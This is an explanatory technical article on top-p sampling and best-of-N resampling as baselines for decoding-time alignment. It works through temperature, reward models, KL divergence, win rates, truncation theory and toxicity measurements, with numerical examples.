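# Top-p sampling and best-of-N resampling as baselines for decoding-time alignment

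## Decoding, reward models and the purpose of a baseline

Decoding-time alignment methods aim to make a language model's replies more helpful or less harmful without retraining the model. They keep the weights learned in training fixed and change only the procedure that turns the model's probabilities into text. Researchers also call this inference-time or test-time alignment.

The main attraction of decoding-time alignment is that it avoids the expense of retraining. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) note in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* that developers may have to retrain a model again for each new application, group of users or change in safety requirements. A decoding-time method keeps one frozen model and changes how it generates replies.

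Researchers usually compare decoding-time alignment methods with two simple baselines. Top-p sampling draws each piece of text at random from the more likely candidates, without measuring quality. Best-of-N draws several complete replies, scores each with a second model that predicts human preference, and returns the one with the highest score. (A similar method, threshold resampling, draws replies until one scores high enough.) To interpret a win over either baseline, a reader needs to know how a model produces text, where the scores come from, and how researchers measure the difference between two ways of replying.

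### From a prompt to a reply

A language model works in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a prompt, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The decoding procedure picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, and so on until it picks a special end marker. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities at each step, as Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022), in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, write it:

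$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y is the reply, and y_{<t} is the part of the reply generated before step t.

The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the decoding method chooses which one to take. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which makes it repeatable, but it can miss the most probable reply. Suppose the first token is A with probability 0.6 or B with probability 0.4, and the most probable continuation has probability 0.5 after A and 0.9 after B. Greedy decoding chooses A and produces a reply with probability 0.30, although the most probable reply starting with B has probability 0.36.

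The most probable reply is not always a good one. Wiher and colleagues cite earlier work showing that in machine translation it is often the empty string. Plain sampling instead draws each token at random according to its probability, so the same prompt can produce a different reply each time. Which approach works better depends on the task. In tests on older models such as GPT-2, Wiher and colleagues found that deterministic procedures worked better for tasks with a tight link between input and output, such as translation, while random ones worked better for story generation. No decoding procedure is neutral, so even an "unguided" reply reflects somebody's choice of procedure.

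Temperature is the most common adjustment to plain sampling. The model first produces a raw score for each token, which the literature calls a logit. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the temperature T divides the scores beforehand:

$$p_T(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Take the prompt "Tomorrow the weather will be" and a vocabulary of only three tokens, with raw scores of 2, 1 and 0.

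| Next token | Raw score | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dry | 2 | 86.7% | 66.5% | 50.6% |
| wet | 1 | 11.7% | 24.5% | 30.7% |
| purple | 0 | 1.6% | 9.0% | 18.6% |

At T = 1 the model's distribution is unchanged. Halving the temperature squares the odds between any two tokens, so "dry" goes from 2.7 times as likely as "wet" to 7.4 times. As T approaches 0, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and as T grows without limit, the probability of each of the three tokens approaches one third. At any positive temperature, even an absurd token like "purple" keeps some probability, which *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) names as the drawback of temperature. Top-p sampling addresses this by removing the unlikely tokens.

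### Reward models and what their scores mean

Developers train a reward model on comparisons because nobody can write down a formula for a good reply. An annotator sees a prompt with two replies and marks the better one. The annotator may be a member of the public, an expert, another AI system or an automatic checker. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the choice of annotator determines which distinctions the reward model can learn.

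The reward model itself is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number for a prompt and reply. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the standard training rule from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcome of paired comparisons. If replies A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A is

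$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Two replies with equal scores each have a 50% predicted probability of being preferred. A one-point lead raises a reply's probability to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model to give high probabilities to the replies people preferred. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the preferred reply leads by one point and 1.31 if it trails by one point. This is logistic regression on score differences.

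The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every reply to one prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged. The same score on two different prompts may therefore not mean the same quality. This doesn't affect best-of-N, which compares replies to a single prompt, but it could matter a good deal for threshold resampling that uses one threshold for all prompts.

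*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) describes a worse case that arises within one prompt. Suppose the possible replies fall into two groups, and annotators never compared replies across the groups. The training penalty is then the same whether the reward model scores the first group far above the second or far below it. A procedure that returns the highest-scoring reply will take it from whichever group the model happened to score higher.

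This is why researchers separate the proxy reward from the gold reward. The proxy reward is the learned score that a decoding procedure can compute. The gold reward is the better standard that the proxy is meant to approximate, ideally the considered judgement of the people the model serves. Laboratories also treat their own reward models as proxies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), for example, trains a Bradley-Terry reward model on human preferences, starting from a 72-billion-parameter language model, and calls its score a proxy for the quality of a reply.

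In most experiments the gold reward is itself a stand-in for human judgements, which are expensive to collect. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to label pairs of replies in place of humans, then trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. This design lets researchers measure the gap between proxy and gold, but it can't reveal errors that the gold model shares with its proxies, or places where the gold model departs from what people want.

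*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 reward models, mostly by asking them to find the one correct reply among four, where guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The best model in its table averaged 84.1 out of 100 across six subject areas. On precise instructions, such as answering without the letter "u", the same model found the correct reply only 66.3% of the time, and several other leading models were near 40%. Best-of-N with N = 4 also picks one reply from four, so these results are directly relevant to it. They don't measure its everyday error rate, however, because Malik and colleagues built the test to be hard and deliberately constructed some of the wrong replies.

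### Measuring the change

Suppose a reference model, the unchanged model that generates the replies, answers a certain question well half the time and badly the other half. If we draw two replies, both are bad a quarter of the time. Returning a good reply whenever there is one therefore gives a good answer with probability 0.75.

KL divergence measures how far the new distribution has moved from the reference. It is the average, over replies from the new procedure π, of the logarithm of how much likelier that procedure makes each reply:

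$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

In the example this is 0.75 × log(0.75/0.5) + 0.25 × log(0.25/0.5), or about 0.131 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). A procedure that always answered well would give log 2, about 0.693 nats, and Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, use the same fair coin to show that drawing more samples cannot raise the value above log 2. Swapping the two distributions in the formula changes the result to 0.144 nats.

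Researchers care about KL divergence because a small value suggests that the model has kept most of its earlier abilities. But it doesn't measure whether the change was good. A procedure that answered badly three times in four would also have a KL divergence of 0.131. This is why Beirami and colleagues describe it as customary to plot KL divergence against either the average reward or the win rate.

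The win rate is how often one procedure's reply beats another's for the same prompt, with ties counting half. In the example, the new procedure wins outright when its reply is good and the reference's is bad, which happens with probability 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375. The two tie half the time, which adds 0.25. The win rate is therefore 62.5%, compared with 50% for the reference model against itself. The highest possible win rate here is 75%, because even a procedure that never gave a bad answer would tie whenever the reference's answer was good, which is half the time.

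Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, prefer win rate to average reward because, they argue, reward models learn from pairwise comparisons and the average of a "true" reward may not mean much in practice. This is a reasonable argument, given how little the absolute scores mean. But a win rate ignores margins, so a slightly better reply and a vastly better one each count as one win. It also depends on the judge. If the same reward model selects the reply and judges the comparison, the win rate shows how well the procedure did by that model's scoring, and a person reading the two replies might disagree.

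### What the two baselines are for

Decoding-time methods differ in when they apply the reward. Best-of-N and threshold resampling apply it to finished replies, while guided decoding applies a reward, or an estimate of future reward, to single tokens or blocks of text during generation. *Reward-Shifted Speculative Sampling Is An Efficient Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Aligner* (2025) describes these finer-grained methods as built on best-of-N and threshold resampling.

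A guided method combines a reward model with a particular way of using it, and the two baselines help separate the effects of each. Top-p sampling shows what the language model does without a reward signal, and best-of-N then adds the same reward model in its simplest use.

Suppose, for illustration, that top-p sampling earns an average gold reward of 0 and a guided method earns 1.0. If best-of-N with the same reward model earns 0.9, then nine tenths of the guided method's gain came from having a reward model. If best-of-N earns 1.2, guiding generation did worse than choosing among finished responses. Beating only top-p sampling therefore shows that the reward model carries useful information, but not that guidance during generation was needed. Chittepu and colleagues tested best-of-N alongside token-level methods and found that it did best of the decoding-time methods they tried. A guided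 method might still be worth having if it reached the same reward with less computation, but its supporters would have to measure the computation both methods use.

Papers often label the top-p baseline "unaligned" or "vanilla", but the label describes only the sampling rule, and the model itself may already have had plenty of alignment training. Aouad and colleagues draw their reference replies from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, and Gao and colleagues began from models fine-tuned on human demonstrations. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) acknowledges that the methods it covers may require such tuning first, because the underlying model has to be capable enough to respond to them. If an "unaligned" baseline politely refuses a dangerous request, it does so because of that earlier training. These experiments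 therefore show how much a decoding-time method improves a tuned model, and the improvement may not be the same for an untuned one.

Best-of-N resampling can also use top-p sampling to generate its candidates. In the best-of-N experiments in *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), the policy models generated 16 candidates per prompt at temperature 1 and top-p 0.95, and each of 20 reward models then selected the candidate it scored highest. The reward models could not select a reply that top-p sampling had excluded, however highly they would have scored it.

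## How top-p sampling picks each token

The small chances that plain sampling gives to unlikely tokens add up over a long reply. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* gives an example where implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. The chance that a 500-token reply avoids all of them is 0.97^500, or about one in four million. A single bad token can spoil the rest of the reply, because the model conditions everything that follows on it.

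Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p sampling, which they called nucleus sampling, as a remedy for text degeneration in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. The nucleus is the small group of tokens that holds most of the probability.

### The algorithm

Each time the model produces probabilities for the next token, the sampler goes through five steps:

1. Sort the tokens from most to least probable.
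2. Add up their probabilities from the top until the total reaches p.
3. Discard every token below that point.
4. Divide the remaining probabilities by their total, so that they sum to 1 again.
5. Draw one token at random from the rescaled probabilities.

The total in step 4 is the retained mass. If V is the set of tokens that survive the cut, the rescaled probability of a surviving token i is

$$P'(i) = \frac{P(i)}{\sum_{j \in V} P(j)}$$

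and every other token has probability zero. Take a vocabulary of six tokens and set p = 0.9.

| Token | Probability | Running total | Probability after top-p |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.462 |
| B | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.286 |
| C | 0.14 | 0.82 | 0.154 |
| D | 0.09 | 0.91 | 0.099 |
| E | 0.05 | 0.96 | 0 |
| F | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0 |

The first three tokens have a total probability of only 0.82, so the sampler adds D and stops at a retained mass of 0.91. The retained mass is usually a little above p because the sampler can't keep part of a token. Rescaling multiplies each retained token's probability by 1/0.91, or about 1.10, so A is still 1.6 times as likely as B. The sampler then picks a random number between 0 and 1. A covers the range up to 0.462 and B covers the range from there to 0.747, so a random number of 0.70 selects B.

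Suppose p = 0.9 and the model gives one token a probability of 0.93. That token alone exceeds the threshold, so the sampler discards all the others and rescales its probability to 1. Top-p sampling is then equivalent to greedy decoding for that step, as it is whenever the most likely token has a probability of at least p. A reply generated at p = 0.9 therefore mixes steps where the model is confident enough to leave only one token with steps where the sampler draws at random from several.

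Small changes in p can matter at such steps. If the second most likely token has a probability of 0.03 and p rises to 0.95, the sampler keeps the top two tokens and picks the second about 3% of the time. Values of p between 0.9 and 0.95 are typical, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*.

### Top-k and min-p

Top-k sampling, which is older than top-p, keeps the k most probable tokens, whatever their probabilities, then rescales and draws as top-p does. Nguyen, Baker and colleagues (2024) proposed min-p sampling as a replacement for top-p in *Turning Up the Heat*. Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the most probable token's. They recommend a fraction between 0.05 and 0.1.

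The table below applies all three rules to the six-token example and to a peaked step with probabilities of 0.93, 0.03, 0.02, 0.01, 0.006 and 0.004.

| Rule | Tokens kept, spread-out step | Retained mass | Tokens kept, peaked step | Retained mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 4 | 0.91 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Top-k, k = 4 | 4 | 0.91 | 4 | 0.99 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.1 | 5 | 0.96 | 1 | 0.93 |
| Min-p, fraction 0.05 | 6 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.93 |

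Top-k and top-p keep the same tokens on the spread-out step, but on the peaked step top-k also keeps three tokens that top-p discards, with a combined 6% chance of selection. Lowering k to 1 would fix the peaked step but make decoding greedy on the spread-out one. Holtzman and colleagues argued against any fixed k for this reason, since there may be hundreds of reasonable next words in one place and only one in another.

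Min-p also adapts to the model's confidence. On the spread-out step, a fraction of 0.1 gives a cut-off of 0.1 × 0.42 = 0.042, which keeps E (0.05) and excludes F (0.04). On the peaked step, the cut-off rises to 0.093 and only the most likely token passes. Min-p and top-p differ in practice in how they treat the tail, the tens of thousands of very unlikely tokens in a real vocabulary. Min-p compares each token with the cut-off separately, so the size of the tail doesn't affect it. Top-p adds tokens until they hold a fixed share of the total probability, so it has to include tail tokens if the tail's combined share grows large enough.

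### Temperature before or after the cut

The tail's share of the probability grows as the temperature rises, so it matters whether software applies the temperature before or after cutting the tail. The two orders give the same result at a temperature of 1, but different results at a temperature of 2 with p = 0.9.

| Order | Tokens kept, spread-out step | Tokens kept, peaked step | Chance of the leading token, peaked step |
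|---|---|---|---|
| Cut, then temperature | 4 | 1 | 100% |
| Temperature, then cut | 5 | 4 | 70% |

A temperature of 2 replaces each probability with its square root and rescales. On the peaked step, this lowers the top token's probability from 0.93 to 0.63, so top-p needs three more tokens to reach 0.9. Sampling at this step, which always chose the top token before, now chooses another token 30% of the time. Temperatures below 1 have the opposite effect. At 0.5, applying the temperature before the top-p cutoff leaves three tokens on the spread-out step, while applying it after the cutoff leaves four.

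The effect is much larger with real vocabularies. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.93 and the other 0.07 is spread evenly over 70,000 tokens, at one in a million each. At a temperature of 2, the top token's probability falls to 1.4%, because the 70,000 square roots add up to about 70 while the top token's is below 1. Top-p at 0.9 would then keep about 63,000 tokens, nearly all of them nonsense. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 would still keep only the top token. Real tails are less even, but *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* (2026) measured effects of the same order. With the temperature applied first, raising it from 1 to 2 increased the median number of tokens kept from 2 to about 90,000 for top-p, and from 1 to 14 for min-p.

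Min-p does loosen as the temperature rises, at a rate that is easy to work out. Temperature T raises the ratio between any token's probability and the leader's to the power 1/T. With a fraction b, a token therefore passes if

$$\left(\frac{P(i)}{P_{\max}}\right)^{1/T} \ge b, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{P(i)}{P_{\max}} \ge b^{T}$$

For b = 0.1, the required ratio is one tenth at a temperature of 1, one hundredth at 2 and one thousandth at 3. Nguyen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence about rainbows that should end in "light", to which the model gives 98.3% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 3, top-p leaves "light" with a 38.2% chance and min-p leaves it with 80.9%. (Other researchers dispute the size of min-p's reported benefits on benchmarks, but this arithmetic doesn't depend on them.)

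Popular software differs on whether to apply the temperature before or after the top-p cut. According to *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)*, Hugging Face's library, vLLM and SGLang apply the temperature first, while llama.cpp cuts first by default. A baseline reported as "top-p 0.9, temperature 1.5" is therefore not fully specified without the order or the software.

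### The original experiments on GPT-2

Holtzman and colleagues designed top-p because the language models of 2019 produced dull, repetitive text when they followed the highest probabilities and gibberish when they sampled from the full distribution. To compare decoding methods, they gave GPT-2 Large (762 million parameters) the openings of web documents and generated 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each method.

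Holtzman and colleagues mainly measured perplexity, which summarises how probable a text is under the model. A perplexity of 12 means that the model gave the tokens a geometric average probability of about one in 12. They argued that the perplexity of good generated text should match that of human writing rather than be as low as possible, because people rarely choose the most predictable word for long. They also counted how many passages ended in a loop, with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

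| Method | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text | 12.38 | 0.28% | – |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% | – |
| Beam search, 16 beams | 1.48 | 28.94% | – |
| Plain sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% | 0.67 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 6.88 | 0.78% | 0.19 |
| Top-k, k = 640 | 13.82 | 0.28% | 0.94 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 13.13 | 0.36% | 0.97 |

Beam search keeps several partial texts and extends the most probable ones, so it finds more probable passages than greedy decoding does. Both methods got stuck repeating phrases because each time a phrase recurred, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability of recurring again. Plain sampling avoided these loops but drew so many unlikely tokens that the perplexity of its text was nearly twice that of human text. Top-p sampling at 0.95 came close to human text in both repetition and perplexity.

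The last column, HUSE, combines human and statistical evaluation. For each method, Holtzman and colleagues had 20 people rate how typical each of 200 passages seemed. They then used those ratings and the model's probabilities to train a classifier to distinguish human from generated text. A higher score means the classifier did worse at telling them apart, so top-p's 0.97 was the best result.

The score of 0.97 is for a smoothed version of top-p. Truncated methods at first scored near zero, even though people liked their text, because human writing regularly contains tokens to which these methods give zero probability. Holtzman and colleagues therefore mixed 10% of the untruncated distribution back in when they generated the passages for scoring, and did the same for top-k.

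Top-k with k = 640 nearly matched top-p on perplexity and HUSE and fell into repetitive loops slightly less often, so the two methods are closer than usually described. Holtzman and colleagues point out that people rarely used values of k above 100, which is a fair reason to prefer top-p, since it worked at its ordinary settings. But the GPT-2 results are much stronger evidence against greedy decoding and plain sampling than against top-k with a well-chosen k.

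### Why removing tokens can help

Holtzman and colleagues blamed degenerate text on an "unreliable tail" of low-probability tokens, but they didn't prove that cutting this tail removes the right tokens. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, gave conditions under which it does. They compared the model's probabilities with the "true" distribution of next tokens. They acknowledged that it is unclear what a "true" distribution means for natural language, and used the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in.

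Suppose the model never gives any token less than a fraction c of its true probability. The model's probabilities must sum to 1, so if no token can fall far short, no token can have much too high a probability either. Writing P for the model's probability and P* for the true one, the bound for any token i is

$$P(i) = 1 - \sum_{j \neq i} P(j) \;\le\; 1 - c\,\bigl(1 - P^*(i)\bigr) \;\le\; P^*(i) + (1 - c)$$

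A token that could never come next has a true probability P*(i) = 0, so the model can assign it a probability of at most 1 − c. A sampler that keeps only tokens with model probability above 1 − c therefore never picks an impossible token.

In the six-token example, c = 0.95 gives a threshold of 0.05, and all four tokens that top-p keeps are above it. With c = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2 and the guarantee covers only A and B, although top-p still keeps C and D. The condition applies to every token in the vocabulary, including very rare ones. If the model gives one obscure word half its true probability, c can be no higher than 0.5, and the guarantee covers only tokens with a probability above 0.5. Real models probably make errors that large routinely. The theorem shows how a cut-off can work, but it doesn't guarantee the sets of tokens that top-p keeps in practice.

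Finlayson and colleagues note that any cut-off, even a well-chosen one, will discard some tokens that could really occur. If the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one. One source of such errors is that GPT-2 computes its scores for the whole vocabulary from only about 700 to 1,200 numbers, so it can't represent every possible distribution. They built a sampler that uses this structure to reject some high-ranked tokens and keep some lower-ranked ones. In pilot tests, annotators preferred its text to that of a comparable threshold method by 43% to 38%, with the rest ties. A version built on top-p did significantly worse than the others in early trials, and the researchers dropped it.

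Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding as Optimisation on the Probability Simplex*, approach truncation from another direction. (The simplex in their title is the set of all valid probability distributions over the vocabulary.) They treat each decoding step as a choice of a whole distribution q, from which the sampler then draws. If s(i) is the model's raw score for token i, the best q maximises

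$$\sum_i q(i)\,s(i) \;-\; \lambda \sum_i q(i)\log q(i)$$

The first sum is larger when q favours high-scoring tokens. The second part is larger when q spreads the probability out, and λ sets its weight. When λ = 0, the solution is greedy decoding. When λ > 0 and there are no other restrictions, the solution is softmax with temperature λ.

In this formula, temperature alone can never remove a token. The slope of q log q goes to minus infinity as q(i) approaches zero, so moving a tiny amount of probability onto a token that has none always improves the total. Top-p therefore needs a separate constraint that sets q to zero outside the nucleus. Maximising the total under that constraint gives the rescaled probabilities from step 4 of the algorithm.

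At λ = 1, this is the same as finding the distribution on the nucleus with the smallest KL divergence from the model's own distribution. Rescaling the probabilities of the kept tokens gives that distribution. In the six-token example, dividing the four kept tokens' probabilities by 0.91 gives a KL divergence of 0.094 nats, while giving each of them 25% would give 0.261.

But this derivation assumes that the nucleus has already been chosen. It equally justifies rescaling after top-k or any other choice of tokens, so it can't show that p = 0.9 is a good cutoff. Ji and colleagues contrast this with sparsemax, which replaces the second part of the formula with a penalty on the squares of the probabilities and can set low-scoring tokens to zero without a separate constraint. For three tokens with scores of 3, 2 and 0 and λ = 2, sparsemax gives probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0, while softmax gives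 0.55, 0.33 and 0.12. Ji and colleagues also define the nucleus from the model's original probabilities and apply the temperature afterwards, as llama.cpp does by default, whereas it is more common to apply the temperature first.

### Whether truncation still improves accuracy

The case for top-p began with GPT-2, and newer models may need it less. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested thirteen open-weight models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and OLMo families. The models answered 50 grade-school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark and 50 ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, three times each, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. The usual defaults are between 0.6 and 1.0, so 1.3 is higher than most systems use.

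Under plain sampling, seven models were robust, losing at most 10 percentage points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3. The other six were fragile, losing between 17 and 38 points. The fragile models failed mainly by running on until they hit the token limit or by never stating an answer that the grading program could read, and rarely by giving more wrong answers. In a sample of eight cut-off replies from Llama-3.1-8B at a temperature of 1.3, all had broken down into strings of unrelated words.

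La Rosa then compared plain sampling with four truncation rules on six of the robust models: top-p at 0.95, top-k at 40, min-p at 0.05, and top-nσ, which keeps tokens whose raw scores are within a set number of standard deviations of the highest. None consistently improved accuracy at temperatures of 0.7 and 1.0. The largest gain in 96 comparisons was 3.3 points, and only one comparison had a 95% confidence interval entirely above zero, about what chance would produce.

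The study is small enough to have missed a modest benefit. With 50 questions per task, its upper confidence bound on the largest gain was 9 points. La Rosa also ran each rule at only one setting. Still, a large effect of top-p on these models at normal temperatures should have been visible.

On the fragile models truncation helped a good deal, and Llama-3.1-8B shows the pattern most clearly. The table gives its accuracy on MMLU-Pro.

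| Sampling rule | T = 0.7 | T = 1.0 | T = 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 47.8% | 39.7% | 7.0% |
| Top-p, temperature first | 51.3% | 46.0% | 16.0% |
| Top-p, cut first | 50.3% | 46.7% | 37.5% |
| Top-k, temperature first | 51.2% | 43.3% | 26.8% |
| Min-p, temperature first | 51.2% | 50.8% | 39.5% |

At temperature 1.3, plain sampling lost roughly 41 points. Top-p recovered only 9 of them in the common order, which applies temperature before cutting the tail, and about 30 when the cut came first, as the tail probabilities would suggest. Greedy decoding scored 54.0%, higher than every entry in the table, so lowering the temperature is the simplest remedy for this model on questions with one right answer.

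Robust models also fail at high enough temperatures. La Rosa also tested Gemma-3-12B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B at temperatures of up to 2.0. Without truncation, each model's accuracy eventually dropped to less than half of what it had been at 0.7. Top-p raised the temperature at which this happened in half of the model-task combinations, and min-p raised it further. This helps explain why papers that propose new truncation rules often report large gains. They tend to test at temperatures of 1.5 to 3, where plain sampling has already failed.

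A model's training also affects its fragility. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B share a base model but were trained differently afterwards, and Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama lost 38. A model's size and family are therefore not enough to predict whether its baseline needs truncation. La Rosa suggests checking how often replies hit the token limit or omit an answer as the temperature rises. This check requires no answer key.

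These results may not apply to very long replies. La Rosa stopped replies at 512 tokens on GSM8K and 1,024 on MMLU-Pro, and switched off the extended reasoning that some models can produce before answering. In a small check with reasoning switched on, Qwen3-8B, one of the robust models, lost 10 points on MMLU-Pro between temperatures 0.7 and 1.3.

Dia (2026), in *Adaptive Nucleus Truncation for Long-Form Reasoning*, compared sampling without truncation to a rule that adjusts its cut to the model's uncertainty, and reports that the rule's benefits grew with the token limit. The average gain across the benchmarks scored in percentages was 1.9 points with a limit of 8,000 tokens, 3.8 points with 16,000 and 5.2 points with 32,000. On competitive programming, the rule hurt performance at the shortest limit and helped at the longer ones. But Dia tested a single model and applied the rule while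 training it by reinforcement learning, so part of the gain may come from better training. The rule also works on raw scores rather than cumulative probability, so these results are only indirect evidence about top-p.

La Rosa's results suggest that a top-p baseline will be about as accurate as plain sampling for a robust model at a temperature of 1 or below. With a fragile model or a higher temperature, the choice of sampling rule and the order of operations can change the baseline's accuracy by tens of points, and a guided method could appear better only because the baseline produced gibberish. La Rosa measured only accuracy on questions with one right answer, whereas alignment researchers mostly compare open-ended replies.

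## What top-p sampling changes in a model's behaviour, and what it leaves alone

Top-p sampling ranks tokens only by probability, so it keeps a harmful continuation if the model gives it a high probability and may discard a good one if its probability is low.

Suppose a user asks for something dangerous and the first token determines whether the model refuses. The model assigns 93% probability to a token that begins a refusal and 7% to one that begins a compliant answer. With plain sampling, the model complies 7% of the time. With top-p at 0.9, the second token is discarded and the model always refuses. If the probabilities are swapped, top-p removes the 7% of refusals and the model always complies. Raising the temperature before applying top-p can undo this effect. At a temperature of 1.5, the leading token's probability falls from 93% to 85%, which is below 0.9, so top-p keeps both tokens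 and the less likely behaviour occurs 15% of the time.

Top-p doesn't always favour the majority behaviour, because it filters tokens rather than behaviours. If a model can start a refusal with any of 20 first tokens, each with a probability of 3.5%, and can start complying with only one, at 30%, it refuses 70% of the time under plain sampling. Top-p at 0.6 keeps the compliant token and only nine of the refusal tokens, so compliance rises from 30% to 49%. At 0.9, it rises only to 32%.

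### The KL divergence of truncation

Top-p divides the probability of every token it keeps by the retained mass Z. The ratio between the new and old probabilities is therefore 1/Z for every token that it can draw, and the KL divergence at one step is

$$\sum_{i \in V} \frac{P(i)}{Z} \log \frac{P(i)/Z}{P(i)} = \log \frac{1}{Z} = -\log Z$$

The probability of a reply is a product over its tokens, so the logarithms add up. Writing π_p for the model with top-p and Z_t for the retained mass at step t, the divergence for whole replies is

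$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_p \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_p}\left[-\sum_t \log Z_t\right]$$

The average is over replies that top-p itself produces, because the retained mass at each step depends on the tokens before it.

| Retained mass at every step | KL per token (nats) | KL over 100 tokens (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 10.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.051 | 5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.0 |
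| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.1 |

If top-p sampling retains 0.95 of the probability mass at each step, a 100-token reply whose tokens are all kept becomes about 169 times as likely as it was without truncation, whether the reply is kind or cruel.

The retained mass can't fall below p, so the first two rows are also upper bounds on the total over 100 tokens at p = 0.9 and p = 0.95. Real values are lower. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) reports average retained masses of 0.92 at p = 0.9 and 0.96 at p = 0.95 for five open models run over human-written text. Those averages would give roughly 8.3 and 4.1 nats per 100 tokens, but they are only rough guides because the formula requires the sampler's own replies. *Truncation Samplers Are Nested* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026), which tested newer models on maths and science questions, describes retained masses as near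 1. If 80 of 100 steps keep 0.999 of the probability and the other 20 keep 0.95, the total is only 1.1 nats.

The reverse divergence, from top-p to the untruncated model, is infinite whenever top-p removes anything, because the model gives some probability to replies that top-p can never produce. A top-p baseline has zero divergence only if the researcher uses the top-p distribution as the reference.

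A large KL divergence needn't mean a large change in behaviour. The divergence of 5.1 nats in the example is more than best-of-N reaches with N = 100 (at most 3.6 nats), although best-of-N selects for reward and top-p doesn't. Khanbayov and Kurban ran Qwen3-1.7B on grade-school maths problems under top-p at 0.95 and min-p at 0.05, linking the two samplers so that they produced identical text until one drew a token that the other had discarded. Within 256 tokens the texts had split on 73% of 200 prompts, yet accuracy differed by only 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 3.4). Different solutions can reach the same number, and accuracy on maths would not pick up a change in tone or in willingness to refuse.

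### Toxicity at p = 0.9

The best-known early measurements of harmful text under top-p come from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020). The researchers collected 100,000 sentences from English web text, cut each in half and gave the first half to a language model as a prompt. The model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt, up to 20 tokens long, with top-p at 0.9. An automatic classifier, Perspective API, scored each continuation from 0 to 1 for toxicity, meaning rude or disrespectful language likely to drive people out of a discussion.

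Their main measure, expected maximum toxicity, is the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt, averaged over prompts. They also counted how often at least one of the 25 continuations scored 0.5 or more.

| Model | Maximum toxicity, non-toxic prompts | Maximum toxicity, toxic prompts | At least one toxic continuation, non-toxic prompts | At least one toxic continuation, toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
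| GPT-1 | 0.58 | 0.78 | 60% | 90% |
| GPT-2 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 48% | 88% |
| GPT-3 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 50% | 87% |

Top-p sampling did not keep these models from writing toxic text, even after harmless openings. The figures cover only p = 0.9, so they don't show whether truncation raised or lowered toxicity.

Gehman and colleagues also tried cutting words by content, setting the probability of every word on a list of slurs and profanities to zero. This filter, which misses hateful sentences that contain no listed word, reduced the share of non-toxic prompts with at least one toxic continuation from GPT-2 only from 48% to 43%.

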